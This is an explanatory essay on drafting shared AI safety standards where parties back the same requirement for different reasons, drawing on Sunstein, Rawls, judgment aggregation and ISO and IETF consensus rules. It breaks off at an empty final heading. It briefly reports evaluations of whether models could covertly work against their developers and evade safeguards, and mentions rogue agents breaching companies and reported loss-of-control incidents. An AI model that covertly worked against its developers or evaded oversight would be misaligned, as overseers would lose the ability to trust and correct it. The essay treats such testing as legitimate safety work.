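# Drafting shared AI safety standards when developers and regulators agree on requirements but not on reasons

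## Who writes shared AI safety texts, and why their reasons differ

A shared AI safety standard is a text in which AI developers, governments or standards organisations set out what they will do, or expect others to do, to keep AI systems from causing harm. These texts typically cover model testing, protection against theft and misuse, accident reporting and record-keeping. Some are laws, some are technical documents for engineers, and others are short signed pledges. The people who negotiate them come from companies, ministries, security agencies, consumer groups and insurers, and they often agree on a measure without agreeing on its purpose.

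OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the US government both support outside testing of new AI models, but for different reasons. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will test whether OpenAI's models, including some not yet public, could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. The concern there is losing control of AI systems, while the US government's is hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies.

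Buyers want tests too, for commercial reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurance staff, academics and a few employees of AI developers, argues that businesses will adopt AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) only if they trust them. It cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted deliberately slowing adoption for fear of errors. It advises insurers to test the agents and use the scores to set premiums.

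Suppose all three parties sign one sentence: "The developer shall let an independent party test each model before release." The duty to allow this test is a requirement, meaning anything a party must do or is asked to do under a text. Fear of losing control, fear of cyberattack and the wish for buyers' trust are rationales, the reasons parties give for accepting a requirement. The sentence is a common text, meaning one wording that several parties adopt, whatever its legal force.

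### Kinds of text, from declaration to statute

AI safety texts differ greatly in legal force, and their titles are a poor guide to it. The G7's "Code of Conduct" for AI is a political declaration, while the EU's "Code of Practice" is based on a law that carries fines.

Governments negotiate joint declarations, which courts cannot enforce. In the Hiroshima Process Code of Conduct, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI for transparency reports, risk assessments and safeguards, and more than 50 other countries had endorsed the code by mid-2025 (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*). A developer that ignores the code risks little more than criticism.

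Developers make voluntary commitments, often with a government as host, and these apply only to the companies that sign them. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Nobody can fine a company for breaking such a commitment, but it can still have some influence, since OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four evaluators.

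Experts in a standards body write consensus standards, aiming for general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues. For example, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published ETSI EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI, in January 2026. It has 13 principles covering the life of a system from design to retirement (Help Net Security, *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026), and national standards organisations approved it by vote (IDM, *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, 2026). Following such a standard is voluntary, and a company that departs from it loses only the right to claim conformity. That can change when a more powerful body adopts the standard. Australia has based mandatory rules for smart devices on an older ETSI standard (IDM, 2026), and Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to encourage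 insurers to take certain AI standards into account, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover.

Codes of practice are more closely tied to the law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support, describes one accepted way for providers of such models to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing is optional, and providers may show compliance by other means, though Soder and Prović expect those who do to face closer scrutiny. Penalties are for breaching the Act and can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A signatory that departs from the Code has therefore not automatically broken the law, but it loses its easiest way to show compliance.

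The European Commission requests harmonised standards, and the European standards organisations write them. The Commission reviews the result and may cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authorities must show that the company does not comply. A company that doesn't follow the standard commits no breach, but it has to prove its compliance some other way.

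The first of these for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports the citation, which gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert says the citation took effect on 14 October 2026. The standards organisations had published the document in July, more than two months before it had this legal effect.

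Statutes rank above the other shared texts. Legislators write them, and they bind everyone within their scope, whether they agreed or not. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses a prohibited practice, such as social scoring, faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). But a statute can depend on lower-ranking documents. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and legislators cited the late arrival of harmonised standards as one reason.

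### The organisations

Much of the international work happens in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies. It produced ISO/IEC 42001:2023, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

In Europe the main committee is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. It drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act, and experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings to check that drafts fit the Act, but do not take part in the drafting. Outsiders have found the process hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) sets out a request that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho made to the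 Commission in November 2026. An Ombudsman inquiry document also describes how a complainant questioned the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the mix of experts in JTC 21. That mix matters a good deal because the standards rest on agreement between different interests.

The EU AI Office is part of the Commission and supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It organised the work on the Code of Practice. According to Soder and Prović, it can request information, interview company staff, impose fines and, in extreme cases, call for a model's removal from the market.

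The United States has no equivalent regulator, but a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the most capable models for national-security risks and spreads good practice. Until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the AP anonymously that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

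The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with no public authority. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work out shared safety practices among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### Six families of reasons

Much of the difference in these organisations' reasons comes from their different jobs, but people in the field also disagree about how capable AI will become. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) contrasts people who expect that AI systems will soon be able to do all human cognitive labour with those who think this impossible and picture something like much better versions of today's chatbots. Both groups could support the same testing rule while having quite different dangers in mind.

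Catastrophic risk is the gravest of the reasons on offer. Trout and colleagues name loss of control alongside the collapse of critical infrastructure and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they doubt that ordinary insurance can carry such losses. Their concern is partly financial. In their worst case a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could wipe several trillion from economic output, because insurers would suddenly withdraw cover. (The authors write for themselves, and their employers have not endorsed the report.)

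National security overlaps with this but focuses on hostile actors and strategic weakness. The signatories of the White House accord, including President Trump, promised controls in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A text's co-authors can indicate this focus as clearly as its wording. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, co-wrote the ten voluntary practices that NIST's centre issued for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

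European texts emphasize fundamental rights more. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) justifies the quality-management standard by the harm that faulty or biased systems can do to people's health, safety and rights. Its examples include hiring and law enforcement. This rationale would hold even if AI never became more capable than it is today.

Another reason is product quality and the trust that comes with it. The accord's signatories speak of developing AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that the consumer organisation ANEC, which worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, wanted clear requirements that would strengthen consumer protection and accountability. Sellers and consumer advocates both want a product that works, but the sellers' reason is sales.

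Legal certainty is another reason, and probably an underrated one. The Commission tells providers that harmonised standards will give them a clear path to compliance and reduce the risk of legal challenges. A company can want these benefits even if it doubts that the underlying law is needed.

Finally, bodies concerned with competitiveness can want opposite things. The European Commission wants common rules so that firms compete on equal terms in Europe, and its draft request for the AI Act standards named a level playing field among its aims, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. CAISI wants to shield American firms from rules set by others. Its stated mission, as Soder and Prović quote it, was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

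Organizations give different reasons for EN 18286. Its makers cite rights and legal certainty, ANEC cites consumer protection, and the Commission adds competitiveness. A provider that adopts the standard has to build the same quality system, whichever reason it finds persuasive.

### When a difference of reasons becomes a difference over the requirement

Comparing CAISI's mission with the Commission's suggests that the goals behind AI safety requirements converge less than the requirements do. Soder and Prović see an "almost remarkable consensus" on how to govern the most capable models, and they sum up the international landscape as "convergent goals, divergent methods". But the common ground they list is, in broad outline, a set of requirements: risk management, model evaluations, cybersecurity and outside scrutiny.

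Broad wording can also hide a disagreement about the requirement itself. The three parties might all accept the sentence about independent testing but disagree about who the tester should be, what the tester should look for and who may read the results. Somebody who fears losing control of AI will want specialists with long and deep access. OpenAI has promised its evaluators model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and training data. A security agency will care most about the model's hacking ability and may prefer to keep the findings secret. An insurer needs a score on which to base a price, so secret findings are of little use to it.

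The question of who counts as an outsider has already caused friction. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute's skill and independence make it an ideal tester for a party worried about runaway systems, but a party worried about national security also has to consider that it is part of a foreign government.

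Drafters can check whether parties disagree about a requirement or only about the reasons for it by asking each party to spell out the details of the duty. If the answers match, the parties differ only in their reasons, which a common text doesn't need to address. If the answers differ, they disagree about the requirement, even if they would all sign the short version. For example, the Commission found that the goals and definitions in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality system that the AI Act requires, so it asked CEN and CENELEC for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

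Asking the parties directly for their reasons is less reliable, because legal and security risks give them grounds to withhold some. California sued OpenAI in the same month that the company named its evaluators, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If a developer gives loss of control as its reason for accepting outside tests, such a plaintiff can quote that against it. Security agencies that fully explain what they fear may show an attacker where to look. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the US testing framework remained unpublished after its completion in August 2026. This security concern may be why, though the secrecy could have other causes.

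A stated reason also invites further demands. If a company says it accepts testing because its next model might be catastrophic, people will ask why it is building the model. Some reasons would look bad on paper. A large developer may welcome an expensive requirement because smaller rivals can't afford it, but it is unlikely to say so in a drafting committee.

Most parties probably have several reasons and choose which to make public. OpenAI said that independent reports would give the public a clearer view of how developers manage risk, that evaluators might uncover failures it had not anticipated, and that the work supported its commitments under the accord. In ITPro's view, political pressure had forced the company to act. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered most, but they can check whether the four evaluators get the access that OpenAI promised.

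## How parties can agree on a rule while disagreeing about its reasons

People often accept the same rule without agreeing on the theory behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argues that judges who disagree about liberty, equality or religion can still decide cases together because they agree on who wins and on a fairly modest explanation, and leave the deeper questions unresolved. Legislators can likewise vote for the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some think humans have obligations to nature, others value stable ecosystems, and others think an obscure species might one day yield a medicine.

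In Sunstein's terms, completely theorizing a subject requires a general theory and the steps that lead from it to a concrete conclusion. Few people manage this, and groups rarely do. Groups differ in whether they agree on the theory, the steps, or the conclusion.

Sometimes people agree on a general principle but not on what it requires. For example, people who agree that murder is wrong may disagree about abortion. American legislators have created large regulatory agencies while agreeing only that regulation must be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". People who took no part in the agreement then have to work out what those words mean.

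An agreement can also lie between a general theory and a particular case. Many Americans accept that government may restrict speech only if it poses a clear and present danger. They disagree about the philosophy that supports this principle and about whether it would allow the government to stop a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

Sunstein is most interested in agreement on particular results and the low-level rules that produce them. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, and its application to a driver called Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. The requirement "The developer shall let an independent party test each model before release" is nearly as specific, though the parties still have to decide who counts as independent.

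Sunstein's recommendation leaves room for reasons. He says judges almost always give them but keep them narrow. Supporters of outside testing could do the same by agreeing that developers tend to overlook faults in their own models. They could accept that reason whether they fear runaway AI, fear hackers or want to reassure customers.

Sunstein prefers this method for practical reasons. Judges have many cases and little time, and they must keep working with colleagues whose deepest beliefs they may reject. He quotes Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. "We couldn't", Breyer said, because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. Breyer suggested that doubters rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and compare their list with their friends'.

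### Overlapping consensus and convergence

Sunstein's idea is easy to confuse with what John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies all endorse the same political principles of justice. A Catholic might accept freedom of conscience because she thinks faith must be free, and a utilitarian because he thinks it makes people happier. Rawls required each of them to accept the principles as morally right, not just as a truce, and to keep to them even after gaining the power to impose something else.

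Sunstein says that he and Rawls both want stability among people who disagree. Rawls seeks it in abstractions that people can accept despite disagreeing about particulars, while Sunstein seeks agreement on particular cases among people who disagree about abstractions. Sunstein doubts that abstract principles are common ground, because citizens disagree about what is right as well as about what makes a good life, and many of them distrust abstractions altogether.

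Public justification is the idea that a law which coerces people is legitimate only if each of them has sufficient reason to accept it. The philosophers Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), and Kevin Vallier, in *Liberal Politics and Public Faith* (2014), defend a convergence view, on which each person may have a different reason. A believer's religious reason can help justify a law even if her atheist neighbour rejects it, as long as the neighbour can see why it is a reason for her. Some other philosophers hold that a law must be justified by reasons that everyone shares, or at least could share.

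This makes it easier to support a law, but also easier to object to one. If someone has good reason, by her own standards, to prefer no law at all to the one on offer, that law is not justified. Gaus and Vallier have in mind people who have thought the matter through, so a careless objection would not count. A drafter can make the same comparison. Neither the insurer nor the security agency would get its favourite rule on publishing test results, but if both prefer a published score with confidential details to no testing at all, that version passes the test.

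Convergence is a standard for judging whether a law is legitimate, whereas Sunstein mostly describes how lawyers do their work. The judges he describes may have no theory of their own, or be unsure of the one they have. The ideas also differ in what people can appeal to in later arguments. When something new happens, Rawls's citizens have their shared principles, and Sunstein's judges have earlier cases and the narrow explanations they gave for them. Parties who merely converge on a text may share only its wording.

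### Maritain and the UNESCO survey

A famous example of agreement without shared reasons comes from the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948. During the drafting, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, asked thinkers around the world, including the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, about the philosophical basis of human rights. According to *Jacques Maritain on Anti-Semitism and Human Rights* (Lorenzini, 2018), the respondents listed largely similar rights but justified them in very different and sometimes incompatible ways.

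Maritain had expected this. "We agree about the rights, providing we aren't asked why", he said. He thought a search for a common justification would end in arbitrary dogma or permanent division, but that a practical agreement on the list of rights was possible and sufficient. He himself believed that human rights came from natural law and ultimately from God, but he did not think others had to share that belief to sign.

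The survey was much less important than the story suggests. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who searched the archives, gives the details in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 surveys in the spring of 1947 and received around sixty replies. A committee of experts wrote a report on them for the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Declaration. Most of the Commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey. At a closed session in Geneva that December, the Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, against distributing the report to member states or using it in the drafting.

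Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* explains how the survey came to look influential. UNESCO published 30 of the replies in 1949, with an introduction by Maritain. Mary Ann Glendon relied mainly on that volume for a chapter of *A World Made New*, her 2001 book on Eleanor Roosevelt and the Declaration, and by 2005 almost every reference to the survey led back to her. Some people then cited the survey as proof that human rights were universal, which Goodale considers implausible.

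He found 22 further replies in the archives, as well as letters from people who had refused to take part, some of whom objected to the whole project. Morris Ernst, who co-founded the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that "we are finished with the era of passing general resolutions" about liberty. The British art historian Herbert Read did reply, but only to say that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist on a universal scale. Ernst and Read's disagreement extended to the rights themselves, not just the reasons for them.

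Maritain's remark still describes such an agreement well, but the survey is poor evidence that anyone had reached one, because it consulted intellectuals who were not being asked to sign anything. The governments that negotiated the Declaration may well have bargained in the way Maritain described, but only the records of their negotiations could show this.

### What happens when a committee votes on the reasons first

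Maritain's advice not to ask why has some support from logic. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit study judgment aggregation, which is how a group combines its members' opinions on connected questions. They have shown that a group can contradict itself even if every member is consistent.

Suppose a three-person committee is considering the rule on outside testing. Ana supports it because she fears losing control of AI systems. She thinks outside tests will do little to stop hackers and buyers can look after themselves. Ben supports it for cybersecurity reasons, and he regards runaway AI as science fiction and customer trust as the sellers' problem. Carla wants buyers to trust AI products and thinks the other two dangers are exaggerated. They vote as follows.

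| | Lost control is a good reason | Cybersecurity is a good reason | Buyers' trust is a good reason | Adopt the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Fails 1–2 | Fails 1–2 | Fails 1–2 | Passes 3–0 |

Let L, C and T stand for the claims that lost control, cybersecurity and trust are good reasons, and R for the claim that the committee should adopt the rule. Each member accepts the same formula:

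R if and only if (L or C or T)

Each member's own votes fit this formula. The majority's votes are not-L, not-C, not-T and R, which do not fit it.

The result therefore depends on the procedure. If the committee votes on the rule directly, the rule passes unanimously. If the committee must first approve at least one reason for the rule by vote, the rule fails even though nobody opposes it. The problem gets worse in larger groups. With ten members who each hold a different reason, every reason would lose 1–9.

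Someone who quietly wants the rule to fail can exploit this by proposing that the committee first agree on its aims, which sounds like good practice. Sunstein mentions in a note that strategic behaviour can arise when several people each want to make their own rationale part of the law, but he leaves the problem aside.

A better voting system would not remove the difficulty altogether. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all of a few reasonable-sounding conditions when the questions are logically connected in this way. The procedure must handle any consistent set of opinions each member might hold, and it must treat members equally. It must decide each question only from the votes on that question, using the same method for every question. The group's answers must be complete and consistent, and must include everything they imply.

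The committee has to give something up, and it would probably lose least by giving up completeness. It can adopt the rule without taking a position on L, C or T individually, which is called an incompletely theorized agreement. The members could even add that at least one of the three reasons is good, since that statement also passes 3–0, but it wouldn't identify which one.

The example is extreme because each member rejects both of the other members' reasons. Real parties often have several reasons. Suppose Ana also accepts Ben's reason, Ben accepts Carla's and Carla accepts Ana's. Every reason now passes 2–1, and the committee can vote in any order. But standards committees usually seek consensus rather than a bare majority, and each reason still has one opponent. If those opponents press their objections, a body that insists on agreeing on its reasons first could still get stuck.

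Voting on the reasons also has advantages. A committee that has agreed on its reasons can explain its decision, and outsiders can predict what it will do next. Pettit has argued that groups with a lasting purpose come under pressure to reason consistently over time, much as a person does. A committee that votes only on results may adopt a rule next year that is hard to justify alongside the one it adopts today.

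### The case for such agreements in AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to a division among AI researchers and policy specialists. Some worried mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others about what much more capable systems might do later. Stix and Maas thought the two groups exaggerated their differences and would have more influence on governments if they acted together.

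They set two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement. The underlying dispute should be hard to resolve, either because nobody can settle it soon or because there isn't time to work through it, and the groups should share an urgent practical problem. They suggested several areas where both conditions might hold, including military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that people could misuse. On publication, one group might worry about criminals exploiting a new model and the other about the long-term risks of developing advanced AI openly, but both could still ask researchers to think about misuse before publishing.

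Stix and Maas argue partly from history. They contrast nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two scientists in 2003 helped to polarise the field, with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA. Their other example of success is the experts who opposed anti-missile defences and prepared the ground for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases suggest that a united field has more influence, but they are weaker evidence that unity works without shared reasons. Stix and Maas themselves say that the opponents of missile defence spread a new understanding of how nuclear deterrence works, which means these experts shared a fairly ambitious theory.

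Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can be brittle, because the parties have never worked out exactly what it covers and may not know which new question will break it. They regard it as a stopgap and think deeper debate is still necessary in the long run. It can even do harm if it stops a conversation too early, since two groups that settle quickly on one policy might, with more discussion, have found another that they both preferred. Stix and Maas also point out that their proposal assumes AI issues are urgent, which some people would dispute, though this assumption was more contentious in 2021 than it is now.

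Stix and Maas's most useful warning for drafters is about vagueness. If everyone agrees that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", they have avoided the argument about theory but still have no policy. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario". They recommend staying close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

Neither of the two groups they had in mind would have had to obey the policies it was proposing, whereas most AI safety standards bind one of the parties, the developer. A developer that agrees to outside testing has to pay for it, open its systems and perhaps delay a product. It therefore has practical grounds for resisting the rule, and these remain even if the parties leave their reasons for the rule unstated.

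### Agreement on research, and what it leaves open

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a recent test. It came out of a conference that Singapore organised that May, and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Rival companies and rival states rarely put their people's names to the same document, but these contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of the British, Korean and Japanese government AI safety institutes.

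The contributors group their priorities under risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse. They give several reasons for these priorities. They say doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are among the main obstacles to adoption, so research on both would help innovation as much as safety. Elsewhere they cite cyberattacks, pandemic weapons, the sexual abuse of children and the loss of human control. A reader who cares about only one of these concerns can still support much of the agenda.

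Stix and Maas might well count the Consensus as a success. It is wide-ranging, and much of it is specific enough to guide a funding decision. But the Consensus also explains why agreement was fairly easy. Companies and countries compete on AI capabilities, but it argues that a shared safety agenda serves every party "at little to no competitive cost", except where sensitive intellectual property is involved. It also describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document.

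A duty is different because someone has to carry it out. OpenAI and Alibaba can both want better tests for dangerous capabilities without accepting that they must run them, let outsiders check the results, or hold back a model that fails. One of the priorities is secure access to models for independent evaluators. Research can show how to provide it safely, but the parties would still have to decide which developers must grant it, to whom and at what stage.

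Some of the priorities are evidence that agreement on duties is missing. The contributors want research into practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and clear red lines for AI abilities that could undermine human control. They agree that such limits would be useful, but that doesn't mean they agree on where to set them. A company that expects its next model to fall just above a proposed limit has more reason to dispute that limit than it had to dispute the research.

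The section on child safety shows the gap most clearly. The contributors say that the science there is comparatively mature, and that the obstacles are standardisation, adoption and the need for safeguards that people can't easily remove. They make a similar point about AI incidents in general, arguing that existing methods could have prevented many recent ones and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

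A companion report partly specifies duties by setting out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. According to the report, the supporting practices and evidence vary a good deal. Some principles already have tools that make common standards easier, while managing many interacting agents is still a research problem. A drafter could turn least privilege into a requirement fairly soon, but a principle such as "multi-agent stability" would be much harder to check.

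### When the rule meets a case nobody foresaw

An agreement without shared reasons may fail the first time its members meet a case they did not foresee. Suppose the rule that Ana, Ben and Carla adopted requires a test "before release", and a developer trains a powerful model that it never releases. Its staff use the model internally to write software and run experiments. Carla sees no need for a test, because the model has no buyers. Ana wants one urgently, because people can lose control of a system inside a company as well as outside it. Ben's answer depends on whether the model can reach the internet.

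All three signed the same sentence, and each can honestly claim to be applying it as they understood it. If the text had named loss of control as the reason for testing, Ana would have had the better argument, but Ben and Carla might not have signed it.

Sunstein accepts that incompletely theorized agreements have "obvious disadvantages". He advises deciding each new case when it arises, at the lowest level of abstraction that will settle it, and adding more theory only if nothing simpler works. He writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who disagree about an abstraction move to a more particular question.

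Lawyers often do this by analogy. If the committee has already decided that a trial with twenty business customers counts as a release, its members can ask whether use by thousands of employees is more like that trial or more like an engineer trying out an unfinished model. They might agree on the answer without agreeing on what the rule is for.

Sunstein can add that shared principles don't prevent such disputes either, since people who agree that murder is wrong can still disagree about abortion. Similarly, if two people both feared losing control of AI, that would narrow their argument about the unreleased model but not end it. One might want outside experts to examine the model, while the other worries that giving them access would make it easier to steal.

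This reply is good when someone has the authority to decide the new case. Sunstein was writing about judges, who have to give a ruling that the losing side must accept. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which helps people to make a constitution, from agreement on particular practices, which helps them to live under it. Courts are largely responsible for getting from the first to the second. Regulators, and ultimately courts, can also settle disputes over a European AI rule. The companies behind a voluntary pledge usually have no judge, so each can keep its own reading or leave.

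The reply also depends on having earlier cases that are close enough to compare. A court that deals with speeding has thousands of them, but a committee on advanced AI may have two or three, because the rules are new and the technology changes quickly. A court that gets a minor traffic case wrong can also do better in the next one, whereas a committee that decides not to test a dangerous model may be unable to undo the harm.

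The low-level reason the parties share can settle some new cases. Ana, Ben and Carla agree that developers overlook faults in their own models, so all three will object if a company hires its own subsidiary as the "independent party". That reason doesn't settle whether the unreleased model needs testing, because it concerns only who should do the testing.

When drafters ask each party to spell out the duty, they can ask about awkward cases such as the unreleased model. Ana, Ben and Carla could then have written "before release or internal use", or expressly excluded internal models. No one will foresee every case, so the parties will also need a person or body whose decisions they are all prepared to accept.

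## Who holds the pen, and when a draft counts as agreed

Every committee has to choose who writes the draft and how to decide when it is finished. Both choices affect how much the parties' reasons matter. Members who vote on a whole document may never discuss why each of them supports it, but a chair who weighs objections one at a time has to ask members for their reasons.

Suppose a draft standard requires developers to let an independent party test each model, and its introduction gives loss of control over AI as the reason. Ben, who worries about hackers and not about runaway AI, accepts the requirement but rejects the introduction. His options depend on which drafting body he belongs to.

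### Consensus and voting at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC committees can reach consensus without unanimity. *Guide 2* requires that there be no sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned, and that the committee try to take account of every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

The *ISO/IEC Directives*, the two organisations' rules of procedure, define "sustained opposition" as views that an important interest maintains in minuted meetings and that are incompatible with the committee's consensus. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are concerned. They must hear the opponents and try to resolve the dispute, but they can go ahead if they can't resolve it.

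A draft normally passes through these stages:

| Stage | Text | Who decides that it can move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | National members of the committee vote, and several must promise to supply experts |
| Preparation | Working draft | Experts in a working group seek consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | The committee's leaders judge whether there is consensus after national members comment; a two-thirds vote can settle a doubt |
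| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national members of ISO may vote, over 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | National members vote again; the committee can skip this if it makes no technical changes after the enquiry |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish the text |

A project leader drafts the text in the early stages, and the experts speak for themselves rather than for their countries. The countries decide whether to approve the draft once voting starts.

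An enquiry draft has to meet two conditions. At least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes that come without technical reasons. Here is an invented ballot:

| | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 20 | 9 | 4 |
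| Other national members | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 10 | 7 |

Participating members in favour: 20 / (20 + 9) = 69.0%, which is above 66.7%

All votes against: 10 / (28 + 10) = 26.3%, which is above 25%

The draft meets the first condition but fails the second. Suppose one of the nine negative votes from participating members came from Ben's national body, which objected only to the introduction. If that objection is not a technical reason, the vote isn't counted. Support among participating members then rises to 20/28, or 71.4%, the share of all votes against falls to 9/37, or 24.3%, and the draft passes.

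Ben's national body could have voted yes and attached a comment asking the committee to change the introduction, but it could not have made its yes vote conditional on that change. The Directives require a member that finds a draft unacceptable to vote no and give technical reasons. The member may then say which technical changes would change its vote to yes.

These rules make it hard to block a requirement by attacking its purpose. Members vote on the document as a whole, not on each reason, so the contradiction that List and Pettit described does not arise. The drawback for Ben is that his country may approve an introduction he thinks is wrong. Other countries may never even hear his objection, because each country has one vote and the companies in his national committee may like the introduction.

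### Rough consensus in internet engineering

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical protocols, tries to avoid voting. In 1992 David Clark, one of its leading figures, summed up its attitude as "We reject: kings, presidents and voting", and said that its members believed in rough consensus and running code. The IETF also has no fixed electorate, because its participants are individuals and anyone can join a working group's mailing list.

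In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, a 2014 memo also known as RFC 7282, Pete Resnick explains that rough consensus should require a group to address every issue, but not necessarily to accommodate it. The chair starts by asking who objects and why. Suppose an engineer says that outside testing would make the model easier to steal. The group could change the draft so that testers work on the developer's premises, or explain why the remaining risk is worth accepting. If the chair is satisfied that the group has properly considered the point, there can be rough consensus even though the engineer still disagrees.

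The number of people on each side therefore matters much less than it does at ISO. Resnick argues that a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has answered. A group might also have rough consensus with only five in favour and a hundred against, for example if the hundred have turned up to repeat an objection the group has already dealt with. IETF groups sometimes hum to show which option they prefer, but Resnick thinks a hum should start a discussion about the objections rather than end it.

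He is also wary of deals in which two people each agree to drop an objection to the other's proposal, because this removes the opposition without fixing the problems they objected to. Diplomats would find his view strict, since they make such deals all the time.

If Ben complained about the introduction, an IETF chair would ask whether his complaint revealed a problem with the duty to test. It doesn't, so the group could settle the matter by rewording the introduction or explaining why it was keeping the original wording. Either way, Ben would get an answer, which the ballot doesn't guarantee.

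The method is harder on people who can't give their reasons. A security agency might know of an attack that would make a particular test dangerous but be unable to describe it in an open meeting, which would leave the chair with nothing to assess. A company that fears a lawsuit if it explains itself would have the same problem.

Rough consensus also works best when the group can find out who is right. Engineers can build a protocol and see whether two machines can communicate. No such trial would settle whether a developer should publish its test results, because the insurer and the security agency want different things from the results. A chair who declared one of their objections "answered" would mostly be choosing between them. Participants can appeal a chair's decision within the IETF, but a regulator or a rival company would need to trust the chair a good deal to accept this procedure.

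### One draft and a neutral drafter

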